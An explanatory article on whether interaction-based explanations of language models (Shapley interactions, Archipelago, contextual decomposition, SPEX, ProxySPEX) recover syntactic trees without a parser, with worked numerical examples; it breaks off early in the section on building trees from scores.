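# Extracting Syntactic Structure from Language Model Explanations Without a Parser

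## Sentence structure and model explanations

Syntax is the part of grammar that governs how words combine into phrases and sentences. In *I prefer a morning flight*, English speakers group *morning* with *flight* and understand *a morning flight* as what the person prefers, although nothing in the written sentence marks these groups. Linguists draw such groupings as trees. A parser is a program that takes a sentence and returns its tree. Parsers are usually trained on thousands of sentences that people have analysed by hand.

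A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them, without training on syntax trees. Since 2018, researchers have published methods that explain a single prediction of a neural network by measuring how strongly words act together, then combining the words into larger and larger groups until one covers the whole sentence. Some of the resulting explanation trees look much like the syntax trees in a grammar book. If the likeness holds up, an explanation tree might serve in place of grammatical structure where no parser is available or where researchers don't want to rely on one.

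### Constituents, dependencies and treebanks

A constituent is a group of words that grammar treats as one unit. The evidence for a constituent comes from where it can appear. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, point out that *three parties from Brooklyn* can stand before a verb such as *arrive*, as other noun phrases can, but *from* alone cannot. They trace an older substitution test to the linguist Zellig Harris. If *man* can replace *intense young man*, for example, the longer string is probably a constituent.

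With brackets for groups, the example sentence looks like this:

(I (prefer (a (morning flight))))

The innermost pair is a noun and another noun that modifies it. Adding *a* gives the noun phrase, adding *prefer* gives the verb phrase, and adding *I* completes the sentence.

A dependency analysis consists of directed links from heads to the words that depend on them, rather than groups of words. Here *prefer* is the root, the one word without a head. Its dependents are its subject, *I*, and its object, *flight*, which in turn has the dependents *a* and *morning*. According to *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), this format is now the more common of the two in language processing, partly because it links a verb directly to its subject and object. It also handles free word order better, because one type of link covers a phrase wherever it appears in the sentence.

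Software can turn constituents into dependencies by picking a head for every group, but linguists dispute many of these choices. In *to fly*, for example, the head could be *to* or *fly*.

A dependency tree is projective if all its links can be drawn above the sentence without crossing. Equivalently, every word between a head and its dependent must depend, directly or through other words, on that head. Jurafsky and Martin give a non-projective example, *JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late*. Here *which was already late* modifies *flight*, while *this morning* modifies *canceled*, so the link from *flight* to *late* crosses the link from *canceled* to *morning*. A method that builds its tree by joining contiguous spans (unbroken runs of words) cannot represent this, because it cannot group *flight* with *which was already late* without including *this morning*.

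A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated with their trees. Typically a parser makes a first pass and linguists correct its output. The Penn Treebank project offers constituent trees for English, Arabic and Chinese. Universal Dependencies, an open community project, has almost 200 dependency treebanks in more than 100 languages, with a shared inventory of 37 relations. Researchers train parsers on treebanks and score trees against them, but treebanks contain errors too. The most widely used English dependency treebanks were converted automatically from constituent treebanks. This conversion always yields projective trees, so the JetBlue sentence would have a wrong tree in those treebanks.

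### Scoring a tree against the reference

The usual measure for constituents is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). Precision is the share of groups in the candidate tree that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of groups in the reference that also occur in the candidate. The standard evaluation of parsers counts a group as correct only if its start, end and label (such as noun phrase or verb phrase) all match. Explanation trees have no labels, so the appropriate measure for them is unlabelled F1, which compares only start and end.

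If a method returns ((I prefer) (a (morning flight))) for the example sentence, its groups of two or more words are *I prefer*, *morning flight*, *a morning flight* and the whole sentence. The reference has *prefer a morning flight* instead of *I prefer*, and the other three groups match. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 3/4.

Conventions can change that score considerably. Every tree contains the whole sentence as a group, so that group always matches, and excluding it gives a score of 0.67. Treebanks also differ in how finely they divide phrases. The Penn Treebank's analyses are very flat, and a flat reference would treat *a morning flight* as three words with no inner pair. Against that reference, only two of the candidate's four groups are correct, recall is two out of three, and the same tree scores 0.57.

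The example also shows why an F1 score means little on its own. A rule that splits off one word at a time from the start of the sentence produces exactly the reference tree, and so a perfect score, without using any model. A method's score is evidence of what the model has learned only if it is higher than the score of such a model-free tree, called a comparison tree.

For dependencies, the unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that receive the right head. Take a crude candidate in which every word depends on the word to its right:

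| Word | Head in the reference | Head in the candidate | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | prefer | prefer | yes |
| prefer | none (root) | a | no |
| a | flight | morning | no |
| morning | flight | flight | yes |
| flight | prefer | none (root) | no |

The candidate gets two of the five heads right, for a UAS of 0.40. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the reference's word-to-word links that the candidate also has, regardless of which end is the head. The reference has four such links, and the candidate has two of them, *I*–*prefer* and *morning*–*flight*, for a UUAS of 0.50. If all the candidate's links pointed the other way, UAS would drop to zero and UUAS would not change.

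UUAS therefore suits methods that show that two words are linked but not which one governs the other. It is also the more lenient measure, since simply linking each word to the next recovers half the links here.

### What a language model takes in

Treebanks divide sentences into words, but language models work on subword tokens, which are pieces of words or, if a word is frequent enough, the whole word. Byte-pair encoding is one common way to produce these tokens. According to the University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides, it starts with single characters, merges the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a body of text into a new unit, and repeats until the inventory reaches a chosen size. BERT, the model used in much of the research on syntax, has an inventory of 30,000 tokens.

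Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Masked Language Models* that parsing into a tree over words requires mapping subword tokens back to words. An explanation tree over words needs the same mapping, as well as a rule for combining the token scores when a word consists of several tokens.

Models also differ in which direction information can flow. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the words after *prefer* in the example sentence cannot affect how the model processes *prefer*. A masked model predicts a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. BERT's training procedure selects 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask symbol and some with random tokens, leaves the others unchanged, and trains the model to recover the originals.

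The type of language model affects what an explanation can measure. In a masked model, any two words can influence each other, and a researcher can hide any word and see what the model predicts in its place. In an autoregressive model, influence runs only from left to right, so any joint effect of *not* and *good* cannot appear before the later of the two words. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the network design behind current language models. It found that BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results, even though autoregressive models have dominated the more recent work.

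### Why a list of word scores misses phrases

An attribution score measures how much one part of the input contributed to a model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the most common explanation of this type as a list (a₁, …, aₙ) with one score for each of the n input tokens. The simplest way to get a score is to replace a token with another input, such as a padding token, and measure how much the output changes. This is a little like Harris's substitution test, but it uses the change in a model's output where Harris used a judgement about grammar.

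Scoring words one at a time can misrepresent how a model treats a phrase. For example, a hypothetical sentiment model might rate *not very good* −2, *very good* +3, *not good* −3 and *not very* −1. If a word's score is the rating of the full phrase minus the rating without that word, *not* gets −5, *very* gets +1 and *good* gets −1. These scores make *good* look mildly negative. They also include no score for *very good*, and adding the scores of *very* and *good* gives 0, while the model rates *very good* +3.

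Real models produce the same effect. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) examined how a sentiment model treated the phrase *used to be my favorite*. In a linear model trained on the same reviews, *favorite* was strongly positive, in the 93rd percentile of all words, but four earlier attribution methods ranked it as neutral or highly negative inside this phrase. The paper introduces a method that splits the sentiment model's output into a part that comes from a chosen phrase alone and a part that involves everything else. This method scored *my favorite* as strongly positive and *used to be* as strongly negative, which is how a person would explain the prediction.

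Once phrases have scores, an explanation method must choose which ones to show. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) arranges them in a tree. For *not very good*, the method first joins *very* and *good* into a positive group, then adds *not*, which turns the group negative. An interaction score determines which parts to join. It measures how far the joint effect of two parts of the input differs from the sum of their separate effects.

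### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that an explanation tree stands in for syntax may mean that the tree matches the one a linguist would draw, that it shows structure the model uses to reach its prediction, or only that it divides the input into units a person can read. A good-looking tree does not support all three interpretations, though it can seem to.

Researchers test whether an extracted tree matches a linguist's by comparing it with a treebank. The extracted tree should have a clearly higher F1, UAS or UUAS score than a comparison tree. These scores do not show how the model computes its output. For example, a mechanical rule that used no model matched the reference tree for *I prefer a morning flight* perfectly.

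Whether the model uses the structure is a question of faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A tree that resembles school grammar is plausible in this sense, but it may not be faithful. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's actual reasons. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

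To show that a model uses the tree, researchers have to intervene by changing the input or the model's internals based on the tree, then check whether the output changes as the tree implies. Graichen and colleagues stress that decoding a grammatical feature from a model's internal states, as a probe does, doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on that feature. Only 19% of the studies in their review used interventions.

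Another approach is to test the explanation method on a model whose rules are known in advance. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained models on artificial languages with a known grammar until they performed perfectly. Some explanation methods recovered the rules, but only under specific configurations. The reasoning, set out in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), is that a model that handles a language perfectly cannot be relying on shortcuts, so a faithful explanation of it must reflect the language's rules. No model handles English perfectly, and the same work leaves open whether success on an artificial language carries over to a natural one.

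Explanations built from readable units should be tested with people, as Singh and colleagues did. They made the less accurate of two models by scrambling part of its weights, and participants used the trees to identify the more accurate one. Participants also rated the trees as more trustworthy than earlier kinds of explanation. Identifying the better model is a practical use of the trees, but the trust ratings are weaker evidence because they measure plausibility.

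A readable unit need not be a constituent either. *Used to be* explains the negative prediction for *used to be my favorite* well, but grammar groups the phrase as (used (to (be (my favorite)))), in which *used to be* is not a unit. An explanation tree that isolates *used to be* scores lower against a treebank, but it may be a better explanation for doing so. Sun reports a similar tension in a comparison of several kinds of explanation on reasoning tasks. Explanations made of interacting spans did best on most properties, but agreement with human annotations of relevant text traded off against one standard test of faithfulness, which removes the highlighted text and checks whether the model's confidence falls.

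### Why anyone would do without a parser

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no parser. Universal Dependencies, the largest open collection of dependency treebanks, covers more than 100 of them. A method that needs only a language model could in principle cover more languages, but how many more is doubtful, because language models are also weaker in languages without parsers. Graichen and colleagues grouped languages on an existing five-level scale of digital support and found that accuracy on tests of syntax rose by about 7 percentage points with each level.

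Where parsers do exist, they make mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin call ambiguity the most serious problem that parsers face. Their example is Groucho Marx's line "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", where *in my pajamas* can attach to the shooting or to the elephant. If a parser attaches the phrase to the elephant and the language model attaches it to the shooting, an explanation that takes its groups from the parser will describe a reading that the model did not use in its prediction.

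Even a correct parse may not match how a particular model groups words. *LS-Tree* (2019) describes a method that parses the sentence, runs the model on the words under each node of the tree, and gives each node an interaction score. The parser alone determines the shape of the tree, and a combination of words without a node gets no score. If a sentiment model treats *used to be* as a unit but the tree has no node for it, the method cannot show this.

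Parser-free trees would be most useful in languages that lack the large treebank needed to train a parser. But checking trees against grammar also takes a treebank, so in most of these languages nobody can yet measure how grammatical the trees are. Small treebanks partly solve this problem, since a few hundred annotated sentences are enough to score trees but usually too few to train a good parser from scratch.

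## Measuring how strongly words act together

Most attribution and interaction scores come from running a model on a sentence and on copies of it with some words removed. Jumelet and Zuidema trace the differences between scoring methods to how each method removes words and how it turns the change in the model's output into a number. Any way of removing words can be combined with any formula, and either choice can change which words seem to belong together.

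In the formulas below, f is the model, n is the number of words in the input, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in the set S remain.

### What goes in place of a removed word

Deleting a word shifts the position of every later word, so most methods replace it with another input instead. There are three common rules for choosing the replacement.

| Rule | v(S) | Possible stand-in for *not* in *not very good* |
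|---|---|---|
| Fixed replacement | f(words in S, a fixed input elsewhere) | a padding token |
| Sample that depends on the remaining words | average of f(words in S, sampled words elsewhere), sampling words that fit S | *a*, *really* |
| Sample that ignores the remaining words | the same average, sampling without regard to S | *the*, *Tuesday* |

A fixed replacement takes only one run of the model for each set S. But a sentence full of padding tokens is unlike most training data, so the model's output may be erratic.

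Filling the gaps with words that fit the remaining ones, sampled from a masked model such as BERT, keeps the input natural. But a good sampler may put back what the method removed. Suppose a sentiment model rates *very good* 0.9 and *not very good* −0.2. If the sampler fills the gap before *very good* with *not* in one draw out of ten, and the other nine draws leave the rating at 0.9, then v(very good) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.79. The sampler has also learned grammar, so when BERT fills the gaps for another model, part of the structure in the resulting explanation tree may come from BERT.

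Sampling without regard to the remaining words avoids this, but it produces strings such as *Tuesday very good*. Jumelet and Zuidema report two reasons for doing it anyway. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the widely used SHAP method, chose it because it takes less computation. Janzing and colleagues argued from causality that removing a word should break its link with the rest of the input, so sampling should ignore the rest.

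The choice of replacement often depends on how much computation it needs. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) uses a padding token because averaging over sampled words takes many more runs. Even a fixed replacement can be hard to choose. When Murdoch and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients, an earlier attribution method, for comparison, they experimented at length before settling on a string of full stops. Numerical problems still made the scores for about 6% of the Yelp reviews unusable.

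The formulas also need v(S) to be a number. For a classifier, this is usually the logit, the raw score of a class before the model converts it to a probability. For generated text, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely the model is to still produce its original answer. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) scores every entry in the model's output separately and takes the length of the resulting vector, so its scores show how strongly two words interact but not whether they reinforce or weaken each other.

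### Scores for single words

Suppose a hypothetical sentiment model receives the input *not very good* and gives an empty input a neutral score of 0. The model's outputs for the 2³ = 8 subsets of these three words are as follows.

| Words left in | v | Words left in | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | not very | −0.2 |
| not | −0.2 | not good | 0 |
| very | 0 | very good | 0.9 |
| good | 0.6 | not very good | −0.2 |

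The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the final output among the words. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe it as a procedure: put the words in a random order, add them one at a time, credit each word with the change it causes, and average over all orders. As a formula, the value of word i is

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

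where S runs over all sets of words that leave out i, |S| is the size of S, and S + i is S with i added.

Three words can be arranged in six orders. *Good* comes first in two of them and adds 0.6 each time. In one order it follows only *not* and adds 0.2, in another it follows only *very* and adds 0.9, and in the remaining two it comes last and adds nothing. Its value is the average, (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0.38. The same calculation gives −0.57 for *not* and −0.02 for *very*, and the three values add up to the output for the whole phrase, −0.2.

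*Very* gets almost no credit because its effects, +0.3 on *good* and −0.2 on *not good*, largely cancel in the average.

### Scores for pairs

Group ablation is the simplest score for a pair. It removes both words and records the change:

Γ(i, j) = v(all words) − v(all words except i and j)

For *not* and *very* this is −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8, for *not* and *good* −0.2 − 0 = −0.2, and for *very* and *good* −0.2 − (−0.2) = 0. Strictly speaking, this is an attribution score for two words at once, not an interaction score, because two words with large but independent effects also get a large score.

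To isolate the interaction, a formula has to subtract the separate effects. For a pair i, j and a set T of other words that stay in the input, the difference is

d(i, j | T) = v(T + i + j) − v(T + i) − v(T + j) + v(T)

It is zero if adding j has the same effect whether or not i is present. The Shapley interaction index averages this difference over all possible sets T:

I(i, j) = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × d(i, j | T)

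With three words, T is either empty or contains only the third word, and each case has a weight of 1/2.

| Pair | d without the third word | d with the third word | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| very–good | 0.9 − 0 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.3 | −0.2 − (−0.2) − 0 + (−0.2) = −0.2 | 0.05 |
| not–good | 0 − (−0.2) − 0.6 + 0 = −0.4 | −0.2 − (−0.2) − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9 | −0.65 |
| not–very | −0.2 − (−0.2) − 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.2 − 0 − 0.9 + 0.6 = −0.5 | −0.25 |

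English grammar groups *very* with *good*, yet this pair has the index closest to zero. On their own the two words reinforce each other by 0.3, but after *not* the difference changes sign, so the two nearly cancel in the average. *Very*–*good* is the strongest pair if the rule for building the tree uses signed scores, and the weakest if it uses only their size.

Shapley values add up to the model's output, but *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the Shapley interaction index loses this property once it covers pairs. In the example, the three word values add up to the true output of −0.2, but including the three pair indices, which add up to −0.85, brings the total to −1.05.

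Part of the reason is a joint effect of all three words. The separate words contribute −0.2 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.4 and the pairs contribute 0.3 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.1, for a sum of 0.3. The remaining −0.5 arises only when all three words are present. The Shapley interaction index gives half of this −0.5 to each of the three pairs, so it counts the joint effect one and a half times.

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley–Taylor index to restore the sum. When it covers words and pairs, a single word gets v(i) − v(none), and a pair gets

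I(i, j) = (2 / n) Σ_T d(i, j | T) / C(n − 1, |T|)

where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items out of n − 1. For three words, the difference without the third word has a weight of 2/3 and the difference with it a weight of 1/3. *Very*–*good* therefore gets 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × (−0.2) = 0.13, *not*–*good* gets −0.57 and *not*–*very* gets −0.17. Together with the word scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.6, they add up to −0.2.

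Here the repair leaves the pairs in the same order, so a tree that depends only on the ranking would not change. The repair matters more to someone who wants to read the numbers as shares of the prediction. Dhamdhere and colleagues also show cases in which the older index exaggerates interactions or gives them the wrong sign.

### Archipelago and Integrated Hessians

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, object to using any such difference as an explanation. In a review containing the negative words *bad* and *awful*, the second word adds less than it would alone. Suppose each scores −1 alone and the two together score −1.2. Their interaction is then −1.2 + 1 + 1 = +0.8, and a reader who sees a positive number next to *bad, awful* will misunderstand it.

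Their method, Archipelago, therefore uses one formula to find interactions and another to score them. To find them, it squares the difference d and averages over just two contexts, one in which all the other words stay and one in which replacement inputs take their place:

strength(i, j) = ½ [ d(i, j | all other words)² + d(i, j | no other words)² ]

This is the formula for inputs that are either present or absent. In general, Archipelago also divides d by the distance between each word's original and replacement values. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups, and gives each group G the output the model produces when only that group is left:

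score(G) = v(G) − v(none)

Because of the squaring, opposite effects no longer cancel, though the strength has no sign. *Very*–*good* gets ½ (0.04 + 0.09) = 0.065 and *not*–*good* gets ½ (0.81 + 0.16) = 0.485. The results for all three pairs show how much depends on the formula:

| Pair | Group ablation | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Archipelago strength | Archipelago score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
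| very–good | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0.9 |
| not–good | −0.2 | −0.65 | −0.57 | 0.485 | 0 |
| not–very | −0.8 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.125 | −0.2 |

All the columns are computed from the same eight outputs. Group ablation ranks *not*–*very* first by size, the Archipelago score ranks *very*–*good* first, and the three interaction scores rank *not*–*good* first. Only *very*–*good* is a constituent, so the choice of formula alone can make the same model appear to follow syntax more or less closely.

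Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, works from the model's derivatives instead of removing whole words. The existing method of Integrated Gradients moves the input gradually from a replacement x′ to the actual input x and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. Integrated Hessians applies the same procedure to its own result, which measures how much feature j affects the importance of feature i:

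Γ(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The double derivative plays the same role as d, since it is zero if the effect of one feature doesn't depend on the other. Each word enters the network as a vector, so a score for two words is a sum over the entries of their vectors. The eight values above are not enough to compute the result, because it also depends on the model's behaviour between the replacement and the real word.

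The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) if the sum includes each feature's interaction with itself, which represents its separate effect. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation after training. They tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the sentence *this movie was not bad*. It correctly rated the sentence positive, and they found a positive interaction between *not* and *bad*. A simpler network that rated the sentence negative had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between *movie* and *bad*.

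### Contextual decomposition

The method with which Murdoch and colleagues separated *my favorite* from *used to be* needs no replacement input, because it works on the numbers inside the network. They developed it for the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word t, an LSTM holds a cell state c, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state h, which it passes to the next step:

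c_t = forget_t × c_{t−1} + input_t × update_t

h_t = output_t × tanh(c_t)

The forget, input and output gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information passes through, and the update is the new content. The network computes all four from the current word and the previous hidden state.

1. Choose a phrase and write each state as a sum, h = β + γ and c = β^c + γ^c. The β parts come from the phrase alone, and the γ parts involve at least some other material. All start at zero.

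2. Split the forget gate, the input gate and the update into contributions from the current word, from the previous β, from the previous γ and from a constant. Each of the three applies a curved function to the sum of these terms, so the effect of one term depends on the others. The method averages a term's effect over the orders in which the terms can be added, as the Shapley value does for words. For two terms y₁ and y₂ inside a tanh function, the share of y₁ is ½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]. If y₁ is 2 and y₂ is −1, the shares are 1.24 and −0.48, which add up to tanh(1) = 0.76.

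3. Multiply out the products in the formula for c. Suppose an input gate of 0.5 consists of 0.3 from the phrase and 0.2 from the context, and an update of 0.1 consists of 0.5 from the phrase and −0.4 from the context. Their product, 0.05, breaks into four terms. The phrase-only term, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, goes to β^c. The other three, −0.12, 0.10 and −0.08, go to γ^c.

4. Add up the phrase terms to get the new β^c, split the tanh as in step 2, and multiply the phrase's share by the output gate to get the new β. Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate whole because splitting it brought no improvement.

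5. After the last word, multiply β by the weights of the classification layer. The result is the phrase's score, a contribution to the logit. The same calculation on γ gives the rest of the logit.

Murdoch and colleagues checked their scores for single words against the weights of a linear model. On film reviews the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp reviews it was 0.52, within the range of 0.34 to 0.56 for the other methods.

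The weak point is step 3, which assigns every term that mixes phrase and context to the context. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that both this allocation and the treatment of curved functions in step 2 are sources of error. The phrase score is also an attribution score, so measuring the interaction between two neighbouring phrases takes a further step, such as subtracting their separate scores from their joint score.

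Contextual decomposition depends on the network's design. Janizek and colleagues saw no straightforward way to apply it to self-attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate words to one another, though a version for transformers has since appeared. Jumelet and Zuidema add that methods for extracting interactions from contextual decomposition allow only contiguous spans to interact. These methods therefore cannot find a direct interaction between a verb and an object several words away.

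### The cost of exact scores

Exact Shapley values and interaction indices both require the model's output for every subset of the input, which takes 2^n runs for n words. Three words take 8 runs, 20 words take 1,048,576 and 30 words take more than a billion. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods for computing interaction indices could handle only about 20 inputs. Many written sentences are longer than that.

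Measuring interactions in fewer contexts reduces the number of model runs. Archipelago needs only the outputs with at most two words present or at most two words missing, which takes 422 runs for 20 words. But it assumes that real words and replacement inputs do not interact in complicated ways.

Chen and colleagues apply the Shapley interaction index to contiguous spans and use only neighbouring spans as context (two in their experiments), on the grounds that words usually interact most with their neighbours. This shortcut is risky when comparing the results with grammar, because it favours the same local groupings as a baseline tree that joins adjacent words.

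Another way to reduce computation is to sample. Singhvi and colleagues add the words in a limited number of random orders rather than every possible order, and cut each input off at 20 tokens. Sampling still takes a lot of computation when a method needs a score for every pair. Janizek and colleagues estimated that the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, even with only 200 samples. Integrated Hessians was slower than competing methods on small inputs but scaled better, because graphics processors can compute many second derivatives at once.

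### SPEX

SPEX reaches about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few groups of words matter. It rewrites the model's outputs as a sum of effects, one for each possible group T of words, using a Fourier transform:

F(T) = (1 / 2^n) Σ_S (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} v(S)

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of words that S and T share. For *very*–*good*, the formula adds the outputs for which both words are present or both are absent, subtracts the rest and divides by 8: (0 − 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 0 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0) / 8 = 0.0125. Multiplying by 4 gives the Shapley interaction index, 0.05. With more than three words, larger groups that contain the pair also contribute to the index, but it can still be calculated directly from the values of F.

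There are as many values of F as there are subsets, so SPEX has to find the large ones without computing the rest. It does so by choosing carefully which words to hide:

- It runs the model on structured sets of masked inputs. Each set yields sums in which many values of F are mixed together. If only a few values are large, many of the sums will contain just one of them.
- It repeats the runs with shifted masks. A shift flips the sign of F(T) or leaves it alone, depending on which words are in T.
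- The pattern of signs therefore identifies T, in much the same way as an error-correcting code lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX uses a standard decoding algorithm from that field.

In the published settings, which allow for groups of about five words, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the input length, so going from 100 inputs to 1,000 takes about one and a half times as many runs. An input of 100 words takes about 20,000 runs, compared with roughly 10 billion possible interactions of five inputs.

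Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered effects predict the model's outputs on 10,000 random masked copies of each input. For long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better than methods that score each part of the input separately. It could also find interactions between distant parts of the input. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are flat sets, whereas SPEX returns combinations. Agreement with the annotators therefore does not confirm that the combinations are right.

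SPEX can fail when many interactions matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) provides some evidence that few do, since the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce language models' outputs on all masked versions of an input with little error. But 3% of all possible groups of words is about 31 groups for a ten-word input and more than 30,000 for a twenty-word input. If the percentage stayed constant, long texts would have too many important interactions for SPEX, so its accuracy on long texts is better evidence that few interactions matter in them.

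### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs per input is still a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut this about tenfold using a second regularity. In 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when one member was dropped from one of the most strongly interacting groups, the smaller group was also among the strongest in more than 80% of cases.

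Gradient boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, are good at learning patterns of this kind. ProxySPEX uses them as a proxy, a cheap model that imitates the expensive one on a single input:

1. Hide random subsets of the words and run the language model on each result.
2. Train the boosted trees to predict the language model's output from which words are present.
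3. Compute the values of F from the trees, which takes no further runs of the language model, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked.
4. If it improves the fit, re-estimate the remaining values on the collected outputs.

The tests covered reviews and paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, question-answering inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and image–caption pairs with 60 to 85 parts. ProxySPEX reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model that scored each part of the input separately. It used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n model runs for an input with n parts. A 25-word sentence would need about 230 to 930 runs, compared with 33.5 million for exact values, so it is realistic to score every pair of words in a small treebank.

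The regularity that Butler and colleagues call hierarchical differs from the hierarchy of a syntax tree. If *not very good* has a strong three-way interaction, the pattern predicts strong interactions for *very*–*good*, *not*–*good* and *not*–*very*. These pairs overlap, so a tree can contain only one of them, and we still have to choose it by comparing the sizes of their scores.

The random masks also raise a problem for syntax. Each mask hides about half the words on average, so the language model runs mostly on fragments, and an interaction that depends on an intact clause may rarely appear in the proxy's training data. Butler and colleagues warn that boosted trees do poorly when interactions are few but not hierarchical, and that the results may misrepresent the language model wherever the proxy fits badly.

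### Proxy methods in 2026

Research in 2026 has mostly tried to correct the proxy's errors. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, present ProxySHAP, which rests on a simple identity:

I(model) = I(proxy) + I(model − proxy)

An algorithm computes the first term exactly from the boosted trees, and for deep trees it is much faster than ProxySPEX. The second term, the interaction left in the proxy's errors, comes from the outputs already collected. This correction makes the result approach the exact index as the number of runs grows, whereas ProxySPEX returns the proxy's interactions even if the proxy is wrong.

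Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by orders of magnitude, and it handled more than 1,000 inputs. However, the correction's random error for interactions among k of n inputs grows roughly as n^(k−1), so Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for inputs with fewer than 30 parts or for very large budgets. Many sentences are shorter than that, so the corrected version is suitable for scoring pairs of words in them. The accuracy figures for longer inputs are less informative about language, because exact values above 25 parts were available only for special cases such as tree models, graph networks and synthetic problems.

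Other methods from the same year improve only the scores of single words. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) fits a formula that includes interactions but uses it to estimate Shapley values. It also proves that the common trick of running the model on each sampled subset and its complement gives the same result as including all pairs in the formula. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Any v is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when present and absent words swap places, and an even part, which stays the same. Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

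The OddSHAP estimator therefore ignores the even part. With about 100 runs per input part, it had the best average rank on eight problems with 14 to 101 input parts. On the only language-model problem, DistilBERT with 14 input parts, it came second to an older proxy method. OddSHAP's gain is of little use for explanation trees, which are built from word pairs, because the Shapley interaction index of a pair depends only on the even part.

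A smaller language model can also act as the proxy. *Focus-LIME* (2026) uses one to find the relevant parts of a long text, then uses the large model's limited budget on those parts alone. Unlike boosted trees, which learn from the large model's own outputs, the small model may rely on different words than the large one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined when an explanation from one model is valid evidence about another. It found that attention patterns, which show how much weight a transformer gives to each word, were very similar in models of different sizes but did not correlate with the words' causal effects on the output. Similar attention in a small and a large model is therefore not evidence that interaction scores from one will hold for the other.

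## Building a tree from interaction scores

Ten words can be nested in 4,862 ways by joining neighbours two at a time, and in more than 34 million ways if any two groups may join. The methods in this section make the join or cut that looks best at each step and never undo it, so they do not compare all of these trees. Suppose the interactions between neighbours in a row of four words have strengths of 4, 5 and 4. A step-by-step method joins the middle pair first, which rules out the tree that joins the two outer pairs, although their combined strength is 8.

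The methods build a tree by either merging words or splitting the sentence. Some use the sign of an interaction score while others use only its size, and some let distant words join. These choices can change the tree even for a three-word phrase.

### Different rules, different trees for "not very good"

In the example from the last section, the Shapley interaction index was 0.05 for *very*–*good*, −0.25 for *not*–*very* and −0.65 for *not*–*good*. The simplest rule merges the two neighbouring words with the highest score. With signed scores, it merges *very* and *good* first, which gives the tree [not [very good]], as in English grammar. With absolute values, it merges *not* and *very* first, which gives [[not very] good].

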